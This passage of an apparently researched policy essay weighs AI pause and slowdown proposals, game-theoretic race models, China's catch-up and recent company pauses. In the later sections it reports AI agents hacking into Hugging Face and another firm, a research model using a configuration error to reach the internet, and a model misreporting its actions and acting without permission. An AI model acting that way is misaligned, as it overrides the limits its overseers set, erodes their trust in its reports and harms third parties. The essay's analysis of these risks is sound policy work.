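The nine-month rule is at least three times as strict as Amodei's waiting period. It would also delay when an AI capable of sabotaging research could influence the training of its successor.

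Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit would be the best option if the government could run it well. A company would have a reason to choose a safer method even if that method needed ten times as much compute, and the company could advance when it had good evidence of safety. But a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, which few people would accept from any other industry. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who also work at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulating models case by case can't succeed because nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers. If they are right, regulators couldn't enforce any risk limit.

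### Who would control the rules?

Critics often accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's law would let the leading companies, which can afford the lawyers, write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never explains how to align the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays both objections.

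The rules would not apply to most start-ups, because they don't train frontier models. The cost would matter to a company that wanted to join the leaders. But almost any effective limit on frontier AI would make joining them harder, including limits that no AI company supports, so this effect alone isn't evidence of regulatory capture.

Other critics fear that the industry will write rules that are too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies AI law, likes many of Amodei's proposals but distrusts his company, Anthropic. He says it has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Westover and Sheffield worry that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

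This is the more convincing version of the charge, because people can test it against what Anthropic does next. In his November essay, Amodei opposed most attempts to prevent states from passing stricter laws. He also wrote that a company should remain liable for harm its carelessness causes, even if it complied with the new law. If Anthropic lobbied for a bill without these terms, Bullock's suspicion would look justified.

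Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Fixed rules, such as a 90-day wait, leave regulators little room to abuse their power, but they may be too strict for one model and too lax for another. A regulator that judges each model individually can avoid this problem, but it has more power to help friends or punish critics. Lifland and colleagues concede that their risk limit would be especially vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Courts could reduce this danger by reviewing an agency's decisions, but that might delay urgent ones.

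Congress may soon have to decide on AI legislation. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. The president, however, has dismissed calls for regulation.

### From six months to five years

The best-known proposal for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies did not pause. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and to include all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly.

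Amodei objected that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying, but supporters of the letter can reply that governments and companies could have spent the six months preparing rules for stronger models. The time limit was still a weakness, because development could resume when it expired even if nobody had become better at controlling AI.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, also from the AI Futures Project, describes a much longer international effort. Countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040, so the agreement would control the pace of AI development for six years before the pause. The plan puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but Lifland and colleagues now suggest that it may be better to start with domestic rules and extend them to other countries as early as possible.

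### Proposals for a ban

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. These conditions are better than a fixed date because they depend on whether the problem has been solved. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, and a determined minority could keep the ban in place for decades.

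Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal regulations. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compares pacing AI development to easing off the accelerator, rather than braking as one should, while driving towards a cliff.

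The temporary pause would affect AI companies more at first, because it would apply to models they are developing now. Legislators would have to write regulations before the pause could end, so companies would have a strong reason to lobby for weak ones. The scope of the permanent ban would depend on how the law defined superintelligence, since AI already does better than most people at many intellectual tasks. If people learned to build superintelligence safely, Altman and Brockman's limits could rise, but the ban would remain in force unless a later Congress repealed it.

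Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would stop much more of today's work. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit new training runs to 10²⁴ operations. This is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and would rule out any new frontier model. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to enforce.

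Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until developers could proceed without risking a catastrophe. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

A treaty that included China would, if it held, answer Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first. He would still have his two other reasons for rejecting a pause: the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant country joined, and suspects he would not support it.

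## Can any actor afford to stop first?

A treaty between the United States and China would spare either country from having to stop alone. Without one, nobody will stop unless somebody goes first. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows that supporters of racing are justified in assuming that whoever stops first would lose only if they hold certain beliefs about the danger of AGI and the prize for building it.

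### One race with three sets of odds

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Two rivals each choose to race or to hold. If only one races, it wins and gets 1, while the other gets 0. If they make the same choice, they count as equals and get 0.5 each. A catastrophe cancels any prize and costs each side 1. Its probability is *p* if one side races and *q* if both do, and there is no risk if both hold. Each side can therefore expect:

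- 0.5 if both hold
- (1 − p) − p if it races alone
- −p if it holds while the other races
- (1 − q) × 0.5 − q if both race

| Odds of catastrophe | If the other side holds | If the other side races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, q = 0.2 | Race: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Hold: 0.5 | Race: 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Hold: −0.1 | Always race |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.4 | Race: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Hold: 0.5 | Race: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Hold: −0.3 | Copy the other side |
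| p = 0.3, q = 0.8 | Race: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Hold: 0.5 | Race: 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. Hold: −0.3 | Always hold |

With the lowest odds of catastrophe, racing is a dominant strategy, meaning it gives each side the better result whatever the other does. Both sides race and expect 0.2 each, although each would expect 0.5 if both held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A country that stops first lowers its own expected result from 0.2 to −0.1, and its rival still has no reason to follow.

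With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, the rivals are in a stag hunt, a game named for two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. If both hold or both race, neither can do better by changing only its own choice, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. A country can safely stop first if its rival sees that it has stopped and believes the stop will last, because the rival then does better by holding too. If neither can see the other's choice before making its own, each should hold only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

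When a second racer more than doubles the danger, as in the last row, holding is the dominant strategy. A country with these beliefs should stop first even if it expects its rival to carry on. It would still face a 30% risk of catastrophe, but joining the race would raise that to 80%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use similar tables, warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to identify the game, but the two-thirds figure depends on the exact numbers. It therefore shows only that a stag hunt requires trust, not how much trust.

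### Which beliefs lead to which game

Suppose a catastrophe costs *D* instead of 1. Racing against a rival that holds then pays only if

p < 0.5 / (1 + D)

With D = 1, the limit is 25%. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning alone is good, the limit falls to 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is half a percent. This is the main argument that the race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone can prefer a mutual halt to racing alone without thinking it probably will.

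Racing against a rival that is already racing is a different decision. It pays only if

0.5 × (1 − q) > (q − p) × D

The left side is the share of the prize that a second racer can expect. The right side is the expected harm from the danger that racer adds. A country deciding how to respond to a rival that is racing can't avoid the danger the rival has already created, so it should ask how much riskier its own entry would make the race.

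| | A second racer adds little danger | A second racer adds a lot of danger |
|---|---|---|
| A lone racer creates little danger | Prisoner's dilemma: always race | Chicken: do the opposite of the other side |
| A lone racer creates a lot of danger | Stag hunt: copy the other side | Always hold |

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, a country expects 0.8 from racing alone, −0.1 from holding while the other races, and −0.25 if both race. If its rival races, it does better to hold, but it would much rather its rival held instead. Each side therefore has a reason to look as committed to racing as possible, which could easily end with both racing, the outcome they want to avoid.

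A government's choice to race depends on the value of winning as well as the risk of catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's case for racing requires the United States to build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then either intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. A government that doubts it could do this should value winning at less than 1, and would then prefer a mutual halt at a lower risk of catastrophe.

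### How careful would the racers be?

Developers also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chooses a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on enmity, *e*. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

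If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team chooses

safety = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, and capabilities vary evenly between 0 and μ. A low μ means that skill makes little difference, so a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams had only half as much enmity, they would take every precaution and there would be no risk. This is a reason to build trust between rivals or merge their projects, even if nobody agrees to stop.

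Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if they also learn each other's. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety.

This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck play a part and vary how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 might give a country a 55% chance of winning in one race and an 88% chance in a more decisive one. They find that a race is safer when rivals can see each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. Rivals that learn they are far apart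 compete less, but rivals that learn they are close compete harder, and the second effect outweighs the first only in a highly decisive race. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build it if he had known that Germany would fail.

The danger also grows if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because each side then relies partly on the other's caution. This matters for AI because a company that loses the race might still release an unsafe system.

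In both models, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. The models can explain how competition erodes safety among people who want to win, but they don't cover what a government would do if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared defeat.

### Does a worse catastrophe discourage racing?

Two economic models seem to give opposite answers. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, let each of two countries develop AGI at a careful pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

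(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, the gain is 1.8. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if they put the harm from the danger below 1.8. If they put it higher, they face a coordination game (RAND's name for the stag hunt), so a worse catastrophe makes cooperation easier.

In this model, even the careful country keeps developing AGI, so the result applies more directly to pacing than to a halt. The danger in the model is also the same whether one country or both accelerate. A country that expects its rival to accelerate can therefore improve its own chances of winning without adding danger, so holding back is never the better choice against such a rival. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies might change if a second racer made a catastrophe more likely.

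Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't discourage racing. He describes a "suicide region" in which rational competitors deploy AGI even though they expect the result to be bad for themselves. He assumes that the winner takes almost everything and that a catastrophe would hit both sides. A country therefore counts the same harm whether it waits or deploys, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice.

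The earlier illustration shows why. Suppose the rival is certain to race, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% whether or not the other country races too. That country expects 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 from racing and −0.6 from holding back. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100 instead of 1, it expects −59.8 from racing and −60 from holding back. Racing is better by 0.2 in both cases, and the difference would be the same however bad the catastrophe was.

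But the cancellation fails if a second racer adds even a little risk. If the risk rises from 60% to 61% and a catastrophe is valued at −100, the expected payoff is about −60.8 for racing and −60 for holding. A country that feared a catastrophe that much should then hold, even if its rival races.

Tan also disagrees with Abraham and colleagues less than it seems. Their model applies before the race begins, when each country may still persuade the other to be careful. Tan's model starts once the race is under way, and he treats the rival's acceleration as given. Both models imply that a country shouldn't hold back alone against a rival determined to race, but they differ on whether the rival has to be that determined.

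A single company is probably closer to Tan's case than a country is. Suppose five equally capable companies race and create a 40% risk of catastrophe, which would fall to 38% if one dropped out. If catastrophe is avoided, each has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize worth 1. Each values a catastrophe at −1. A company therefore expects 0.12 − 0.4 = −0.28 from racing and −0.38 from stopping, so it keeps racing, although all five would be better off if they stopped together. This helps explain why a chief executive can sincerely ask for limits on everyone while continuing to train new models.

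Tan proposes two remedies. One is liability that falls only on whoever deploys a dangerous system, so it doesn't cancel out. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan argues that the rule would still deter careless deployment, because the same technical failures could cause smaller disasters that a company would survive and have to pay for.

The other remedy is to share the prize. In the prisoner's dilemma with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, suppose a lone winner had to give the loser 0.4 and keep 0.6. Racing alone would then bring 0.44, less than the 0.5 from both holding. Holding while the other raced would bring 0.26, more than the 0.2 from racing too. Holding would become the dominant strategy, even though the danger would be unchanged. But a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share.

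Tan also predicts that small disasters won't slow the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. This has been only partly true since the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has slowed down a little, but the leading companies are still competing.

### The threat of sabotage

A country that held back could threaten to sabotage its rival's project, a form of deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call mutual assured AI malfunction. If the threat worked, the rival could not win by racing on alone, so a country could risk stopping first.

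*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is less hopeful. It models the United States and China and finds that both would choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring them the most economic growth. The incentives get worse when the model includes "wonder weapons" that depend on AGI or allows either side to strike first. They improve only when it includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, which could make both countries prefer to limit the spread of the technology.

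*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, because neither country could do enough damage to the other's AI programme without using nuclear weapons. A country that stopped first and relied on sabotage for protection might then be unprotected.

### Should the follower stop first?

The follower may have less to lose by stopping first than the leader does, though most people who discuss stopping first have the leader in mind. If the follower can't win, racing only pushes the leader to hurry. Stopping would still mean losing the race, but it could give the leader time to make its AI safe.

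Suppose the leader will run a 30% risk of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing and a 10% risk if it stops. Suppose also that the follower values winning at 1, losing safely at 0 and catastrophe at −1. If it has a 5% chance of winning when catastrophe is avoided, it expects 0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.265 from racing and −0.1 from stopping. It should stop unless its chance of winning is above about 29%. But if it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, it expects −0.93 from racing and −1 from stopping, so racing is slightly better.

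*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races for risky technologies, has a similar result. A follower holds back until it catches up if it isn't very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile, though greater hostility can change this. Holding back helps only if the leader uses the extra time for safety and has enough of it. A short pause by the follower would achieve little if AI starts improving very quickly or if researchers need decades to learn to control it.

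*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint co-written by Aguirre and Dung, provides the most detailed analysis of unequal rivals. In its model, two states choose at the same moment whether to race or pause. If the winner raced, it runs a 15% risk of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, because pausing only slows it down. Roussel and colleagues also assume that pausing removes the risk entirely, which makes pausing look better than it would if safety research failed.

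The formulas give the following stable outcomes if the winner takes everything and both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. In the right-hand column, the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win | Rivals are level | One has a clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Both race | Both race |
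| 2 times | Both pause or both race | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 4 times | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 times | Both pause | Both pause |

Opponents of a pause fear the case with a clear lead and a cost of 2, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader has good reason to pause first even though it expects the follower to race, since it will probably win anyway and hurrying would mainly add danger. The follower still races because catching up with a cautious leader is its best chance of winning.

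Pausing becomes more attractive when the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible, or when the prize for winning is smaller. In the model, two evenly matched rivals should each pause, whatever the other does, if losing control is at least about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Doubling the measure of uncertainty lowers that threshold to about 2.2 times.

The same formulas lend some support to the idea that the follower should stop first. When one state has a clear lead and losing control is as bad as a safe win is good, the follower's expected payoff is about −0.05 if both race. If the follower could stop first and prove that it wouldn't restart, the leader would do best by pausing too, and the follower's expected payoff would rise to 0.12. But the follower could raise it further, to 0.26, by secretly restarting after the leader paused. It would therefore need some way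 to commit itself to not restarting, or to let the leader check that it had stopped.

A leader could also offer the follower something in return for stopping. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the follower gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact would need no outside enforcer, because both sides would gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. But if the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only for certain sizes of lead.

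The follower will stop voluntarily only if it believes it can't catch up. Beijing may not believe that, because it lags by only months.

### Would a decisive win end cooperation?

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate if they expect to face the same choice many times. Each can threaten to race later if the other cheats now, and the loss of future cooperation may outweigh the gain from cheating. Mathematicians have proved this can work if the rivals care enough about the future and don't know when the game will end. If they do know, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

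Critics of a pause reply that AGI could give one country a permanent, decisive advantage. That country would no longer have to fear punishment for breaking an agreement, so the threat of punishment would fail to deter cheating when it was most needed. These critics consider nuclear arms control a poor precedent, because building one more missile didn't let either side win outright.

Abraham and colleagues include this possibility in a second model. In each round, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving and ending the game. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. They agree to be careful, and if either accelerates once, both accelerate until AGI arrives. The countries can expect 99 rounds of ordinary returns before AGI if its chance of arriving is 1% per round, but only one if the chance is 50%. When AGI is far enough away, cooperation is stable as long as the countries earn more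 from ordinary AI when both are careful than when both accelerate.

In reality, the chance of reaching AGI probably rises as the technology improves. As it rises, rivals would have less future cooperation to lose by breaking the agreement, so the agreement would be weakest just before AGI, when Amodei thinks extra time would be most useful. In Root's model, adding repeated play even makes competition worse.

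But this objection applies mainly to the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, neither side gains by cheating while the other cooperates, even in the last round, because racing alone is too dangerous to be worth the prize. Cooperation then depends on both sides believing that the danger is high, and on each being confident that the other believes it too, rather than on the threat of later punishment.

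### When the rivals disagree

In most of these models, both sides see the same risks. Suppose instead that one government believes p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, while the other believes p = 0.3 and q = 0.4. The optimistic government will race whatever its rival does. The worried one would prefer a mutual halt, but it knows its rival won't stop, so it races too, even though it expects the race to end badly for both.

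If the worried government believes q is 0.8, it will hold even though its rival races. Stopping first would be the right choice given its beliefs, but it would still face a 30% risk that it couldn't control. Stopping first may therefore be in a government's interest even if it doesn't make anyone safe.

A race can also start because each government misjudges the other. Both may believe that racing alone is too dangerous, but both will race if each thinks the other is an optimist. Public statements can make this mistake more likely. When Trump dismisses the dangers of AI, Chinese officials have reason to expect him to race.

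The side that is more worried would benefit from convincing its more optimistic rival, so it has an unusual reason to share research about the dangers. The rival may suspect a trick to slow it down. Experiments that the rival can repeat in its own laboratories would probably be more convincing than warnings, and they needn't reveal how to build a stronger model.

Roussel and colleagues think more people now see the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government AI safety institutes. This evidence mostly concerns researchers, the public and officials, but a few leaders choose whether to race or pause. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay to their paper, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

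Leaders also change. An American president faces elections every four years and may care more about the next election than about a danger ten years away. A new president could see the risks differently, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, or the reverse, even if the technology stayed the same. A rival deciding whether to stop first therefore has to judge the next president's beliefs as well as the current one's.

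## What happens to a leader that slows down?

A government deciding whether to slow down needs to know how soon its rival would catch up. If the United States slowed down, Chinese developers probably would too, because part of their speed comes from American progress. People who oppose a slowdown often assume instead that China would carry on at the same speed and eventually take the lead.

### How much does China learn from American AI?

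A company that trails the leader by a few months can make the same progress for less money. It can use distillation, see which techniques have already worked, and buy datasets and practice tasks for a fraction of what the leader paid when they were new. If the leader stops, the follower can keep learning from what the leader has already released, but it has less left to copy as it catches up.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated how much China gains by following American AI companies. It puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind American AI, and thinks the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow. The estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute starts from the roughly 16-fold American advantage in compute, which on past trends should give a lead of about 13 months. It estimates, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments,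 that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk calls this evidence useful but scarce. It suspects that China gains slightly more than this, because distillation is only one way to follow.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much a slowdown would reduce the American lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each is worth about three months. American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead, or less if Chinese companies slowed down too. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or on automated research to reduce the lead substantially, but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from the public might not reduce it. If American companies kept each new model in-house for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

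These estimates compare countries, whereas Epoch's four-month lag for open-weight models measures how soon anyone can download a given capability.

Chinese companies might keep up anyway if a shortage of chips has led them to use computing power more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason why laboratories with less compute would find better algorithms faster. American laboratories can run more experiments, and they also learn from Chinese innovations.

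China may already be learning less from American models than it did. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest their outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the harvested data by 90–99%. But resellers still offer Chinese customers access to Claude, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding is the skill that most helps AI to build its successors, and hiding the reasoning does little to protect it, because customers can see which files a coding agent edits and which tests it runs. A follower can train on those actions and run the tests to check the results.

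If the new defences work, the United States will have a longer lead but less influence over China's speed, because a Chinese company that no longer learns from American models won't slow down when those models stop improving. Mowshowitz is less worried, because he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. He especially doubts that China would advance the frontier much further after catching up.

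### How long could a leader stop?

An economic model shows how a leader could stop for longer than the length of its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. In the simplest version,

follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

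ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

Suppose the gap is 30 units, the follower's own research adds one unit a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month. The follower starts out gaining five units a month, four of them from diffusion. At that speed it would cover 30 units in six months, but it slows down as it gets closer:

| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
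|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 6 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the gap in six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. The follower begins six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. The six and 12 months are judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, and he calculated the 81% to fit them. The model therefore shows how a six-month lead could allow a year's pause, but it isn't evidence that the United States could pause that long before being caught. If diffusion provided only 41% of the follower's initial progress, it would catch up in 7.6 months, and with no diffusion it would take six.

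A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In the simple example, that means one unit a month. In the full model, the leader normally spends half its compute on capability research, but it could stay ahead with less than 1%. The follower would then be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time to respond to a surprise.

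Governments could also slow the follower. Gan calculates that a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion from the leader would add about 0.6 months to a 12-month catch-up time. Amodei wants export controls alongside a slower pace, and the controls mainly limit the follower's own research. Better protection against theft and distillation would limit diffusion, so it could be about as useful as export controls.

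### When slowing down adds to the danger

Gan also estimates the chance of a catastrophe during the period when AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months. More capable AI and faster progress increase the danger, while safety research reduces it. The follower learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate.

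Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that a leader at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, even without a rival. With the follower racing, the model gives these results:

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Stops for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
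| Stops for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a limit | 97% | 99% |

The last two rows resemble options that Lifland and colleagues proposed for the American government. For a leader without a rival, the rule on older models reduces the risk from 75% to 68%, and the risk limit reduces it to 65%. When a rival is racing, both make a catastrophe more likely than a full-speed race does, at least if the first country to finish ends the danger. They slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower has time to catch up by building systems that are just as capable but less safe. Fixed shares of compute avoid much of this by spreading the delay over the whole period.

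In this model, using the time for safety research reduces the risk with a year's pause from 71% to 29%. But the large reductions assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend everyone. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower also finishes, no policy in the table brings the risk below 86%.

Gan also fixes the follower's plans in advance, so the follower can't invest more or less when the leader slows down. His percentages are too speculative to guide a law, but his warning is reasonable. Before judging a domestic rule, a government should ask when the rule would slow the leader and what a rival would be doing at that point.

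### OpenAI's pauses

American companies can slow down less before a domestic rival catches up than the United States can before China does. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. The leading American companies are often much less than six months apart. In late October, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were one point apart on the Intelligence Index.

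Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, but it didn't shut the company out of the market. Four years later, Anthropic's models were at the top of the rankings.

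After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These measures delayed some of OpenAI's riskiest work, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

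OpenAI said its security work had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the monitored models, and this extra compute use will continue after the pause.

Meta didn't slow down, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It released Muse Glimmer that month, though the model was too small to threaten OpenAI's best. Anthropic did pause some advanced training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes it as the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a pause. Meta's Muse had also broken into another company during a test, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so companies responded differently to similar incidents.

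In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

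Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during those 11 days. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI kept the underlying model and hoped to train it further, so it probably lost little capability by cancelling the release. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on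 the GDPx benchmark.

Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its strongest new models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached first place on the Intelligence Index before Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook it in mid-November. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to such a pause, Google would have ended it in less than two months.

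### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved more people to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, but it kept selling its existing models.

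Its 14-day wait before a new model can help build a successor is a much smaller sacrifice. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the wait would delay progress by about a week, and Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 30 to 45 days. Doubling is plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

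The announcement didn't alarm investors. Anthropic's shares were up about 10% that day, though they had fallen below their initial price the week before, and one day's trading can't show how much the delay affected the price. The company had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so it could afford to wait. The effect on competition won't be visible until 2027, because a model that began pretraining in November wouldn't have been ready to sell immediately.

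OpenAI's experience suggests that a leading company can stop part of its training for about two weeks and remain among the leaders. It is weak evidence about a six-month pause, which would give rivals time to train and release several models. Nobody can know how good OpenAI's models would have been without the interruptions, and the companies have described their losses without saying how many months or customers they lost. Pausing may also hurt a company more than these cases suggest, because companies are more likely to pause when they think they can do so without losing much.

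### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's policy now makes its restraint depend on its position in the race. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged not to release AI above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Time reports that Amodei hoped this would push competitors to make similar commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies.

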